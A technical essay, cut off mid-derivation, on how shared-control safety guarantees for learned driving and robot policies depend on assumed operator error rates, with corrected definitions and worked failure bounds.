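# Assumed bounds on operator error in shared-control safety guarantees

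## Shared control and what a safety guarantee promises

In shared control, a human operator and an automatic policy jointly determine the action that a machine executes, as in a wheelchair that corrects its user's steering, a robot arm under remote control, or a car with driver assistance. In recent work the policy is usually a decision rule learned in training rather than written by hand. Many safety guarantees for these systems assume that, at any step, the operator makes an unsafe choice, or lets one pass, with no more than some small probability.

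If the operator can act at every step and some available action ends in a crash, a guarantee that assumes nothing about the operator's behaviour has to hold even for an operator who takes that action at every opportunity. No useful bound can hold in that case. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) notes that a person who does not understand the system can, in the extreme case, drive it into inevitable failure. A better learned policy doesn't help, since the operator can override it. Anyone who writes a guarantee therefore has to assume something about what the operator does, build a mechanism that overrules the operator, or do both.

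### A vehicle learning to drive

The running example is a vehicle that learns to drive while a supervisor keeps both hands on the wheel, ready to take over. It makes 10 decisions a second and 1,000 decisions a trip, so a trip lasts 100 seconds. These figures follow *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), in which Li, Peng and Zhou trained a driving policy in a simulator under a human supervisor. They capped each trip at 1,000 steps, and 30,000 steps of training took about 50 minutes, or about 10 steps a second.

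At each step the vehicle is in some *state*, which here means the information available for the decision. Li and colleagues used the vehicle's steering, heading and speed, its distance from the road edges, directions to the destination, and 240 distance readings to nearby objects. An *action* is a setting of steering, accelerator and brake. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Behind a slowing lorry, for example, it might brake with probability 0.9 and change lane with probability 0.1. The operator also has a policy, although nobody has a copy of it. The combined policy, which most papers call the behaviour policy, describes what the vehicle does when the operator and the learned policy act together.

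An unsafe action is one that leads to an unsafe state, here a collision or a departure from the road. Let c equal 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. The quantity that most of the theorems bound is the discounted failure count,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, the expectation runs over everything random in the trip, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99. An unsafe action at the very first step then counts 1, one that comes ten seconds later counts 0.37, and one at the last step of the trip counts 0.00004. A vehicle that fails at every step has V = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. (Stopping the sum at 1,000 steps changes that by less than 0.01.) A vehicle that fails with probability 0.001 at every step has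 V = 0.1.

Li and colleagues call V a cumulative discounted *probability* of failure, which is misleading because V can reach 100. V is an expected count of failures, and it stays at or below 1 only if the first failure ends the trip.

Two vehicles that fail in different ways can have the same V. A vehicle that fails with probability 0.001 at each step of every trip has V = 0.1, and so does one that drives 999 trips out of 1,000 perfectly and fails at every step of the remaining one. Discounting can also make a vehicle look safer than it is. One that drives without fault for 99.9 seconds and then crashes on its final decision in every trip has a V of about 0.00004. Even a correct and tight bound on V therefore limits only an average that gives much more weight to the first seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control machines, similarly observes that constraints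 on expected cost cannot guarantee individual actions, and concludes that a separate mechanism must still authorise each command.

### Four ways of sharing control

Which human errors count depends on who has the last word. In the arrangement of the running example, the learned policy drives and the operator takes over when something looks wrong. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compare this to an instructor who sits beside a student driver. (Their instructor was itself a trained policy; the later work put a person in its place.) Li and colleagues write the combined policy as

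$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,[1-I(s,a)]+\pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s)$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the learned policy and $\pi_h$ is the operator's. $I(s,a)$ is 1 if the operator rejects action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $G(s)$ is the probability that the learned policy proposes an action the operator rejects in state $s$.

Suppose the learned policy behind the lorry brakes with probability 0.7 and holds its speed, which would cause a collision, with probability 0.3. If the supervisor always rejects the choice to hold speed and then always brakes, the chance of collision is zero. If the supervisor always rejects it but then brakes only 95 times in 100 and otherwise holds speed, the chance is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. If the supervisor does not notice, the chance remains 0.3. Takeover therefore exposes the vehicle to two kinds of human error, a wrong action while in control and a missed intervention, which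 the usual theorems bound with separate rates, ε and κ. Needless takeovers do not add to V by themselves, but they tire the supervisor.

Missed interventions are easy to overlook because the operator is right to do nothing on most steps. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who supplies input at every step, from a human *on* the loop, who supervises and overrides only when needed. For a human on the loop, the paper includes p, the probability that the human overrides when the automatic controller has not asked for help. Fatigue or too much trust would lower p. Whereas κ describes how often an unsafe action slips past, p describes whether an override takes place at all, but both are assumptions about the operator, which is where the analysis is weak. The paper leaves the calibration of p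 against real operators to future work.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the person drives and the machine overrules. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a "copilot" that replaces the human pilot's action only when its own action has the higher estimated value for every goal the pilot might have. The rate that matters here is how often the pilot proposes an unsafe action *and* the copilot allows it, since the human is not supervising and so cannot miss an intervention. The rule is deliberately lenient, and allows the pilot's action if it would be better for even one goal out of fifty. McMahan and colleagues prove that a near-optimal pilot does no worse with the copilot than without it, and that a very poor pilot assisted by the copilot does no worse than the copilot alone. Both results concern expected reward, so they cover safety only as far as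 the reward penalises failure.

A third possibility is to blend the two commands into one. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, places continuous blending at the most fluid end of the range, with a coefficient α that runs from 0 for full human control to 1 for full robot control. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that taking over is the special case in which the coefficient jumps between 0 and 1. Jansen and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which b(s) is the human share in state s, so comparing guarantees requires checking which way the weight runs.

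The protection a bound on human error provides depends on what the system blends. Jansen and colleagues blend probabilities, so the combined policy picks each action with probability b(s) times the human's probability plus (1 − b(s)) times the machine's. If the human's share is 0.1 and the human would choose the dangerous action with probability 0.2, the human contributes 0.02 to the chance of that action. Lowering the human's share reduces this contribution proportionally but does not eliminate it unless the share is zero. Other systems average the commands themselves, which can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the policy steers right, the average goes straight into it. A bound on human error does not prevent this, because neither the person nor the policy made an error. A guarantee for averaged commands therefore needs a further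 condition on how the two inputs combine.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared takeover and blending on the same pretrained robot policy. Whenever the person moved the controller, the policy's weight fell to 0 under takeover and to 0.5 under equal blending. With 13 people operating a real arm, takeover succeeded in 77.4% of attempts and blending in 64.3%, compared with 34.5% for people alone and 8.3% for the policy alone. In simulation, with 14 people, takeover succeeded in 65.5% of attempts and blending in 44.0%, the same as people alone. Blending did not reduce workload in simulation either, which Zhou and colleagues think was likely because the task required sustained motion directly against the policy's. These success rates, on tasks with cups, pens and drawers, do not measure unsafe actions, but they show that the choice of arrangement can change the success rate by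 about twenty percentage points with the same policy.

Under blending, the operator's error can reach the machine at any step where the operator gives a command. Some designers deliberately ensure that the user always keeps some control. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), for example, limits the robot's weight to 0.8. Giving no command can also be an error. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the policy gets full control as soon as the person's input drops below a small threshold, so a person who fails to react has missed an intervention, just as the driving supervisor would have.

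The last arrangement puts a safety filter between the command and the machine. The filter checks each command, whoever issued it, and changes any that would make failure unavoidable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the command, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for stepping in. The system remains safe provided it starts in a state from which the fallback works and the filter rejects every command that fails the check. These conditions don't include a human error rate, so the guarantee applies equally to a careful driver and one who floors the accelerator at every bend.

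Without an assumed bound on operator error, a safety guarantee depends on the monitor that checks the operator's commands. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on 83 people in a racing simulator. The 29 who drove with the new filter had close to zero failures, and the filter needed no model of the drivers' intentions. Its monitor, however, was a neural network trained over three weeks, and the formal guarantee holds only if what the network learned is valid, which Oh and colleagues did not set out to prove. They also decline to promise that the filter prevents all collisions, since they had not trained it against hostile opponents. Human error still matters with this sort of filter when the monitor misjudges a command or the driver gets into a situation that the training did not cover.

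### What the guarantee covers

A bound on V applies to one policy in one period of use, and a reader who mistakes which one can conclude far more than the theorem proves. The results of Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues, both titled as an "upper bound" of the training risk, apply to training under supervision, and their V is that of the combined policy, including the supervisor. Li and colleagues counted about 30 safety violations over 30,000 training steps. The strongest of their unsupervised comparison methods, which reached a similar success rate, had about 2,770 over a million steps. The rates per step are roughly 0.0010 and 0.0028, so most of the ninetyfold difference in violations came from needing far less driving, and a smaller part from safer driving. A rate of 0.0010 still means about one violation for every 1,000 decisions, or one per full-length trip.

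In joint operation after training, the system has stopped learning but still shares control with a person, who may not be the person who supervised its training. In the vehicle example, this is an owner driving with the finished assistant switched on. McMahan and colleagues, Jansen and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all address this case. An error rate that describes one practised supervisor during an hour of training may not describe the customers who later use the product. Jansen and colleagues estimate a model of the user from data beforehand, and their guarantee explicitly assumes that the user keeps behaving in line with that model.

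Another case is the learned policy acting alone, which is what many people have in mind when they hear that a system trained safely. There is no supervisor in this case, so ε and κ no longer apply. Li and colleagues tested the policy without a guardian on road layouts it had not met in training. It reached its destination in 83% of trips with 0.79 violations a trip, against 98% and 0.16 for the human expert. They also trained a version without the part of the method that discourages the policy from provoking takeovers. That policy learned to head for the edge of the road, because the supervisor would always step in and drive well from there. On its own, it drove off the road and completed no trips. This was a single run, but the mechanism is clear enough, and Peng and colleagues had already warned of it.

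The training bound would have been the same for both versions. Apart from γ, it depends only on the supervisor's two error rates and on how wide a range of actions the supervisor tolerates. If these are equal, the bound is the same for a policy that has mastered driving and one that has learned to rely on the supervisor.

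## Stating the assumption precisely

"The supervisor errs at most once in a thousand" could mean once per thousand decisions or once per thousand trips, and in the running example a trip contains a thousand decisions. The sentence also doesn't define an error or specify whether the rate holds in an emergency or after an hour at the wheel. A theorem must specify each of these, and a bound based on the wrong interpretation can be worthless even if the number is right.

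### What counts as undesired

An action can be undesired because it is unsafe, because a better one was available, or because it goes against what somebody wanted. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human block moves by a program learning Atari games. They separate catastrophic actions, which the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training, from merely suboptimal ones. In their example, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may not hit a pedestrian.

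A limit on suboptimal actions is rarely small, because a driver who brakes slightly too early is suboptimal at many steps. An action contrary to intent can be harmless, as when a supervisor turns left on a clear road although the owner wanted to go right. A safety guarantee should therefore count only unsafe actions, and a performance guarantee should cover the other two kinds.

The definition of a catastrophe also has to be independent of the operator's judgement. Saunders and colleagues let the overseer specify what is catastrophic. An action that the overseer knowingly allows then cannot be catastrophic, so a limit on missed interventions would cover lapses of attention but not errors of judgement. For their experiments, they fixed the catastrophic events in advance, such as losing a life on the first level of the game Road Runner, so they could count misses.

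Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoid the problem with an indicator, the c(s, a) of the previous section, that depends only on the environment and is never given to the learning algorithm. If the next state is partly random, c(s, a) has to be the probability that the next state is unsafe. Takeovers can't replace this indicator, because the supervisor in Li and colleagues' paper could also step in to correct trivial behaviour that endangered nobody.

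### Errors of action and missed interventions

Peng and colleagues make a single assumption about the expert in their method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). In the notation used so far, with $\pi_h$ for the expert's policy, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\,[c(s,a)]\le\epsilon \quad\text{for all states } s,\ \text{with } \epsilon<1$$

Since c is 0 or 1, its expected value is a probability, and ε limits the chance that the expert's next action is unsafe.

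EGPO needs no separate assumption about missed interventions because its expert is a trained policy whose probability density for any action can be computed. The method lets the learner's action through only if that density is at least a threshold η. The expert's total probability of choosing an unsafe action is at most ε, so the region of unsafe actions that pass has a volume of at most ε/η. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, that volume is at most 0.02.

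Nobody can read off the density of a human supervisor, so for their method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), Li and colleagues kept the assumption about ε and added another:

$$\int_{\mathcal{A}}[1-I(s,a)]\,c(s,a)\,da\le\kappa \quad\text{for all states } s,\ \text{with } \kappa<1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions, and I(s, a) is again 1 for a rejected action. Li and colleagues describe κ as a limit on the probability that the human does not intervene when the policy produces an unsafe action. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) repeat the formula and also call it a probabilistic limit in their paper on *HAIM-DRL*, a later driving system built on the same plan.

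However, the integral is a volume, not a probability. Suppose steering and pedal position each run from −1 to 1, and in some state the supervisor fails to reject a patch of unsafe actions that is 0.1 wide in steering and 0.5 wide in pedal position. The patch has an area of 0.05, so the assumption holds in that state with κ = 0.05. If the learned policy always picks an action from that patch, an unsafe action gets through every time, and if it never does, none gets through. κ is the same in both cases because the formula does not include the learned policy.

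The value also depends on the units. If steering is measured in degrees of wheel rotation, from −450 to 450, the same patch has an area of 22.5, and the assumption that κ is below 1 fails even though the supervisor and the car are the same.

The formula also fails when there are finitely many actions. If the vehicle can only brake, hold its speed or change lane, the natural replacement for the integral is the number of unsafe actions the supervisor would accept. This is a whole number, so it must be zero if κ is below 1. The supervisor would then have to reject every unsafe action in every state, so the assumption would rule out the human error it was meant to allow for.

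The mistake carries over into the proofs for both methods, which use the volume as an upper bound on a probability. That step is valid only if the learned policy's density never exceeds 1, but a policy that chooses uniformly from a region of area 0.05 has a density of 20 there.

The repair is to weight each action by the probability that the learned policy proposes it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)}\big[(1-I(s,a))\,c(s,a)\big]\le\kappa$$

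This is the probability that the learned policy proposes an unsafe action and the operator lets it through. It lies between 0 and 1, doesn't depend on units, and works equally well whether the policy chooses among three actions or from a continuum.

The repaired κ depends on both the operator and the learned policy. In the earlier example, a policy behind a slowing lorry proposed to hold its speed with probability 0.3. If the supervisor misses that proposal one time in fifty, the rate of missed proposals is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. If further training lowers the policy's probability of proposing it to 0.01, the rate falls to 0.0002 without any improvement in the supervisor. A κ for a whole training run therefore has to cover every version of the policy, including the poorly trained early ones.

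The assumption can also limit the miss rate, which is the probability that the operator lets an unsafe action through, given that the policy has proposed it. A miss rate of at most 0.02 implies κ ≤ 0.02 for any policy, because no policy can propose unsafe actions with a probability above 1. This assumption does not depend on training, but it gives a looser bound.

I(s, a) also needs correcting because it assumes that the operator always accepts or always rejects a given action in a given state. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from human interventions, models the decision as random. In that model, the probability that a person intervenes rises with how much better their intended action seems than the one they expect from the robot, and falls with the effort of intervening. Replacing I(s, a) with q(s, a), the probability that the operator blocks action a in state s, gives a definition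 that fits people who are not perfectly consistent.

*MILE* also has the person decide whether to intervene based on a prediction of the robot's action, before seeing the action itself. The supervisor would then be especially likely to miss an unsafe proposal that is unusual for the policy, since nothing in the situation would have given them reason to expect it.

Timing also affects κ. Li and colleagues report that human interventions often did not coincide with the faulty actions that prompted them. At 10 decisions a second, a supervisor who reacts half a second late has let five proposals pass, and every unsafe one counts as a miss in the formula. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that the overseer could block each action before it took effect, but they note that this can't be done for inherently fast tasks. On a road, if an action leads to a collision in the next state,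 the supervisor has a tenth of a second to react. No supervisor will have a small κ for such actions unless the danger is visible beforehand, so the definition of an unsafe action has to pick out an earlier moment.

### Per step, per takeover or per trip

Both rates in HACO are per step. An operator who drives whole trips would need an ε of 0.000001 to average one unsafe action in a thousand trips. Step length also matters, because the same ε allows twice as many errors a minute at 20 decisions a second as at 10.

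Under takeover, ε applies only while the operator is in control. In Li and colleagues' study, the supervisor was in control for about 8,300 of 30,000 training steps, or roughly 277 steps per full-length trip. With ε = 0.001, that allows 0.28 unsafe actions by the supervisor per trip, not counting those caused by missed interventions.

Operators and their employers may find it more natural to measure errors per takeover. Suppose a supervisor makes an unsafe move in one takeover out of 50, and each takeover lasts 20 steps. The error rate during takeovers then averages 0.001 per step. But if every error happens at the first step of a takeover, the rate at that step is 0.02, and a bound that must hold at every step has to be at least 0.02. Missed interventions can't be measured per takeover, because no takeover occurs, so they need a rate per step or per unsafe proposal.

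The proof in *HAIM-DRL* applies ε, the probability of an unsafe action, to a person who drives alone from any state onwards. Huang and colleagues describe ε as the probability of an unsafe action *after takeover*, which sounds limited to the steps that follow an intervention, but their formula contains no such restriction. Measuring ε only after takeovers therefore covers less than the theorem needs.

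### In every state or on average

All the assumptions above are uniform bounds, since they hold "for all states". The alternative is an average bound,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\,[c(s,a)]\le\epsilon$$

where d is the distribution of states that the vehicle visits under some stated policy.

A supervisor's average error rate can be far below the smallest uniform bound. Suppose a supervisor never errs in ordinary traffic but takes an unsafe action half the time in an emergency, and one step in a thousand is an emergency. The average rate is 0.0005, while the smallest uniform bound is 0.5. If a different learned policy gets the vehicle into emergencies ten times as often, the average rises to 0.005 with the same supervisor, but the uniform bound stays at 0.5. An average bound must therefore specify the policy that generates the states. In shared control, this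 should be the combined policy, which keeps changing while the learned policy is in training.

An error rate calculated by counting errors in trials is an average. The trained expert in the EGPO experiments had 1.26 collisions per test trip, and trips lasted at most 1,500 steps, so it averaged at least 0.0008 collisions per step. Any uniform ε for this expert must be at least that high, and its rate in the worst state could be many times higher.

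Some theorems assume less than a uniform bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) requires an automatic backup policy to be safe with high probability from the initial state, and explicitly does not require this from every state. The system hands over to the backup when a proposed action's estimated risk exceeds the backup's own by more than a threshold. This calculated rule determines when the backup takes over, whereas a human supervisor decides when to step in and may do so late. A theorem that assumes less about the operator's actions must therefore assume more about when takeovers happen.

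### Whatever happened before

Writing the operator's policy as $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ assumes that the operator's behaviour depends only on the current state. In the driving experiments, the state doesn't include whether the supervisor is tired, distracted or still shaken by a near miss, so an alert supervisor and a half-asleep one in identical traffic count as the same case.

This does not invalidate a bound on the expected number of errors, provided that ε is the true rate averaged over all these conditions. It matters when an argument multiplies probabilities. Suppose the learned policy proposes holding its speed behind the lorry at ten steps in a row. If the supervisor misses each proposal with probability at most 0.1, regardless of what happened before, all ten get through with probability at most 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose instead that the supervisor looks at a phone throughout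 one trip in ten, missing every proposal, and misses none on the other trips. The miss rate at each step is still 0.1, but all ten proposals now get through with probability 0.1.

The stronger version of the assumption limits the error probability given the entire history up to that step:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action at step } t \mid \text{everything before } t,\ \text{operator in control})\le\epsilon$$

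Under this version, the chance of at least one error in n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε limits the error rate only on average over histories, the best general bound is nε. The two bounds differ little for small rates. With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, they are 0.00995 and 0.01. The stronger version therefore adds little when only the chance of an error in a trip matters, but it is necessary when a guarantee relies on the supervisor's second and third chances to intervene.

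The stronger version is hard to satisfy. It fails if the history can include the supervisor falling asleep, because the miss rate after that point is 1. The designer can exclude such histories, for example with a monitor that stops the vehicle when the supervisor looks away, or can settle for the average version and avoid multiplying. Judging which option is realistic requires evidence about actual operators.

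### When every action is unsafe

A uniform bound on human error also restricts the environment in which the human operates. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) describes a car travelling at 80 km/h, 1 metre from the kerb, where a collision is inevitable even with maximum braking. If the kerb were replaced by a wall across the road, the car would cover the last metre in less than a twentieth of a second, so every available action would have a collision as its next state. The probability of an unsafe action would then be 1 for any operator, and no ε below 1 would satisfy the assumption. The assumption in EGPO and HACO is therefore false for every driver if the vehicle's state space contains even one such state.

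Oddly, κ survives this case. A supervisor who rejects every proposal in front of the wall has missed nothing, although the rejection is useless.

The same definition of an unsafe action also attributes errors to the wrong moment. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 80 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the wall a crash is already certain, yet the next state is only about 2 metres closer and contains no collision, so c is 0 for every action. The count rises only at the last step, and the error is attributed to whoever is driving then. If the learned policy drove the car to that point and the supervisor then took over and braked as hard as possible, the crash would count as the supervisor's error of action. Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in Pong, where the mistake that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the loss. They limited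 their experiments to catastrophes that the overseer could avert just beforehand, and noted that driving involves both these and catastrophes that must be averted earlier.

The standard way to handle this in safe reinforcement learning is to classify states by whether failure can still be avoided. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines a state as irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it reaches an unsafe state. A state is recoverable if it is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable, so at least one sequence of actions from it avoids failure. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls such states "viable", and *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls them "indefinitely safe". *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an action as safe only if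 it leads to a recoverable state.

Let R be the set of recoverable states. The assumption becomes that, in every state in R, an operator who is in control has probability at most ε of taking an action that leads out of R. The restated κ likewise bounds the probability that the learned policy proposes an action that leads out of R and the operator lets it through.

This version can be true. From any recoverable state, some course of action avoids failure permanently, and its first step must lead to another recoverable state. At least one action therefore always keeps the vehicle in R, and a perfect operator would have an error rate of zero. The new version also covers every crash, because a vehicle that starts in R has to leave R before it can crash. In the wall example, the undesired action is the failure to brake at about 31 metres, some 14 decisions before a car that never slows would hit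 the wall. If the supervisor let that action through, it is correctly counted as a missed intervention.

Someone still has to work out R. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that failure follows within a fixed number of steps once a state is irrecoverable, so looking that far ahead is enough to recognise one. An engineer therefore doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the system moves. For a car heading straight at a wall at up to 80 km/h, 28 steps are enough, because full braking stops it within 2.8 seconds. Sue and colleagues assume no such horizon and learn a function whose value separates recoverable from irrecoverable states. Their guarantee holds only if that function is exact, so in practice they use a stricter threshold to offset its errors.

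A designer who is unsure about R can use a smaller set, and a human supervisor's reaction time is a good reason to do so. If the supervisor's foot is already on the brake, 31 metres is enough. A supervisor who takes a second to react needs another 22 metres, so the set should exclude states in which the car is at full speed less than 53 metres from the wall. The smaller set works only if every state in it has an action that keeps the car inside the set; otherwise the assumption is again impossible to meet in some states.

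*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies controllers that may misperceive their surroundings. A component called a shield restricts the controller's choices. The proof defines a state as "stuck" if it is not unsafe but offers no action that the shield classes as safe. The paper has to assume that a shielded controller can never reach a stuck state from the initial state, because otherwise no lower limit on safety follows.

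Hardly any state on a two-way road is strictly recoverable if an oncoming driver might swerve at any moment. The assumption therefore has to list the behaviour by other road users under which R is recoverable, such as staying in their lanes and braking no harder than a stated limit. Crashes that result from anything outside the list need a separate probability, because counting them towards ε would again require the operator to do the impossible.

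### A template

With these choices made, the assumption fits into a few lines, with the blanks in italics:

> R is *set of states*, and each state in R has at least one action that keeps the system in R as long as *behaviour of the surroundings*. During *period and conditions of use*, with *operators* and *number* decisions a second, the following two bounds hold in every state in R, whatever happened before. When the operator is in control, the probability that the next action leads out of R is at most *ε*. When the learned policy is in control, the probability that it proposes an action that leads out of R and the operator lets it through is at most *κ*.

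For the vehicle it might read as follows, with rates chosen only for illustration:

> Let R be the set of states from which a driver who starts to respond one second later can still avoid both a collision and a departure from the road, excluding any state from which every action leads out of the set. From each state in R, at least one action stays in R as long as other vehicles keep to their lanes and brake no harder than 8 metres per second squared. The assumption covers training sessions of at most 50 minutes in the simulator, with 10 decisions a second, supervisors who have passed the qualifying test, and an attention monitor that ends the trip if the supervisor looks away. During these sessions, two bounds hold in every state in R, whatever happened before. When the supervisor is in control, the next action leads out of R with probability at most 0.00001. When the learned policy is in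 control, the probability that it proposes an action that leads out of R and the supervisor lets it through is at most 0.00002.

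## From the assumed rate to a bound on failures

Once ε and κ are defined as limits on probabilities, a bound on failures follows in a few lines. The published proofs for EGPO and HACO are longer, and both contain a step that fails for ordinary policies. The examples below use ε = 0.001, κ = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, and κ means the repaired version unless stated otherwise.

### The short derivation

In any state, the vehicle can execute an unsafe action in two ways. The learned policy may propose one that the operator lets through, which happens with probability at most κ. Alternatively, the operator may reject the proposal and then choose an unsafe action. The probability of a rejection is G(s), and an operator in control errs with probability at most ε, so this second possibility adds at most G(s)ε. In symbols,

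$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)}[c(s,a)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)}[(1-I(s,a))\,c(s,a)]}_{\le\,\kappa}+G(s)\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[c(s,a)]}_{\le\,\epsilon}\;\le\;\epsilon+\kappa$$

This limit holds in every state, so it holds at every step of the trip. The discounted failure count gives step t the weight $\gamma^t$, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

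$$V\le\frac{\epsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

With the example rates, V is at most 0.003/0.01 = 0.30.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the policy learns or how wide a range of actions the operator tolerates, and it works for three possible actions as well as for a continuum. It also covers takeovers that last many steps, because only ε applies while the operator is in control.

Keeping G(s) in the formula lowers the bound only slightly, because missed interventions account for most of it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor was in control for about 28% of steps. If that share held throughout a trip, V would be at most (0.002 + 0.28 × 0.001)/0.01, or about 0.23.

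An ε + κ of 0.003 is not especially pessimistic. Li and colleagues' supervised training had about 0.001 violations per step, and *HAIM-DRL* reports almost the same rate, with 29.84 violations over 30,000 steps. Any uniform ε and κ that held in those sessions must therefore have added up to about 0.001 or more.

### From one step to a whole trip

The rates that give a V of 0.30 allow an average of three unsafe actions per 1,000-step trip. V is lower because its discount weights add up to only 100, so a V of 0.30 does not mean a 30% chance of failure.

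The chance of at least one failure in a trip needs its own calculation. The vehicle gets through the first step without failure with probability at least 1 − ε − κ, here 0.997. If it does, it is now in some state, and the uniform bound covers that state too. The chance of getting through the second step is therefore again at least 0.997, and the chance of getting through both is at least 0.997². Over T steps,

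$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure})\le 1-(1-\epsilon-\kappa)^T$$

The argument doesn't assume that errors are independent, although the formula looks like the one for independent coin tosses. It multiplies *conditional* probabilities, each of which is the chance of getting through a step given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Errors can be strongly related as long as the probability at each step stays within the limit. A difficult junction, for instance, may produce several in a row. The worst case is independent errors at exactly the maximum rate.

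This argument requires the stronger version of the assumption, in which the limits hold whatever happened before. Without it, the bound is T(ε + κ), which equals 3 here and is therefore too large to constrain a probability.

Even with the stronger assumption, the example rates only bound the chance of a failure during a trip at 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, so a vehicle that fails on nearly every trip could still satisfy the guarantee. The table shows the bounds for lower rates at 10 decisions a second.

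| ε + κ per step | Bound on V | Bound on the chance of failure in a 1,000-step trip | Average driving time per failure at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.30 | 95% | 33 seconds |
| 0.0003 | 0.03 | 26% | 5.6 minutes |
| 0.00003 | 0.003 | 3.0% | 56 minutes |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1.0% | 2.8 hours |

For the chance of failure to be at most 1% per trip, ε + κ has to be about 0.00001, or one unsafe action in 100,000 decisions. The illustrative rates in the template, 0.00001 and 0.00002, add up to 0.00003, which allows a 3% chance of failure per trip.

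Human drivers in these simulators had violation rates above 0.00001 per step. Li and colleagues' expert averaged 0.16 violations per trip, which is 0.00016 per step even if every trip ran the full 1,000 steps. The demonstrations recorded for *HAIM-DRL* had a violation rate of 0.03, or 0.00003 per step on the same assumption. Both figures are averages, so any uniform bound for either driver must be at least as high.

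Lowering only one of the two rates does little if the other is large. With κ at 0.002, the bound is still 86% per trip even if the operator never makes an unsafe move.

The requirement on ε is easier to meet if takeovers are short. Let N be the expected number of steps per trip during which the operator is in control. The expected number of unsafe actions is then at most κT + εN, which also bounds the chance of any failure. A supervisor who drives for 20 steps a trip could have an ε of 0.00025 and add only 0.005 to the bound. If κ is 0.000005, missed interventions add another 0.005, for a total of 0.01, or 1%. The guarantee then also depends on a justified limit on N, which varies with how often the learned policy gets into situations that require a takeover.

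The same reasoning applies to the template, where the undesired action is one that leads out of the set R of recoverable states. Until the vehicle leaves R, the assumption covers its state, so the multiplication still bounds the chance of ever leaving R. A crash requires leaving R first, so the chance of a crash is no higher. The bound need not hold for the expected *number* of crashes, because the assumption no longer applies once the vehicle has left R, and a simulator that keeps running after a collision could record several more.

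A bound on V alone is a poor substitute for a bound on the step rate. A crash on the last step of a trip adds only 0.00004 to V, so guaranteeing a 1% limit per trip from V alone would require V to be below about 0.0000004. The rate of 0.00001 achieves the same limit with a V of 0.001, because it applies to every step separately. A guarantee should therefore include the step rate and the trip length, even if it also includes V.

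### The performance-difference lemma

Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare the combined policy with the operator driving alone, rather than adding up the two rates. They use a lemma that Kakade and Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) to work out how much reward a program gains when it switches from one policy to another. Replacing reward with the failure indicator c turns the lemma into a statement about safety.

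Let $V_h(s)$ be the discounted failure count if the operator drives alone from state s onwards. The *advantage* of an action is the change in that count if the vehicle takes this action now and the operator drives from the next step, compared with the operator driving from the start:

$$A_h(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_h(s')]-V_h(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state. The name comes from problems with rewards. With failures, a positive advantage is bad. The lemma is

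$$V_b=V_h+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)}[A_h(s,a)]$$

where $V_b$ and $V_h$ are the failure counts of the combined policy and of the operator alone from the start of a trip, and $d_b$ is the distribution of states that the *combined* policy visits, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

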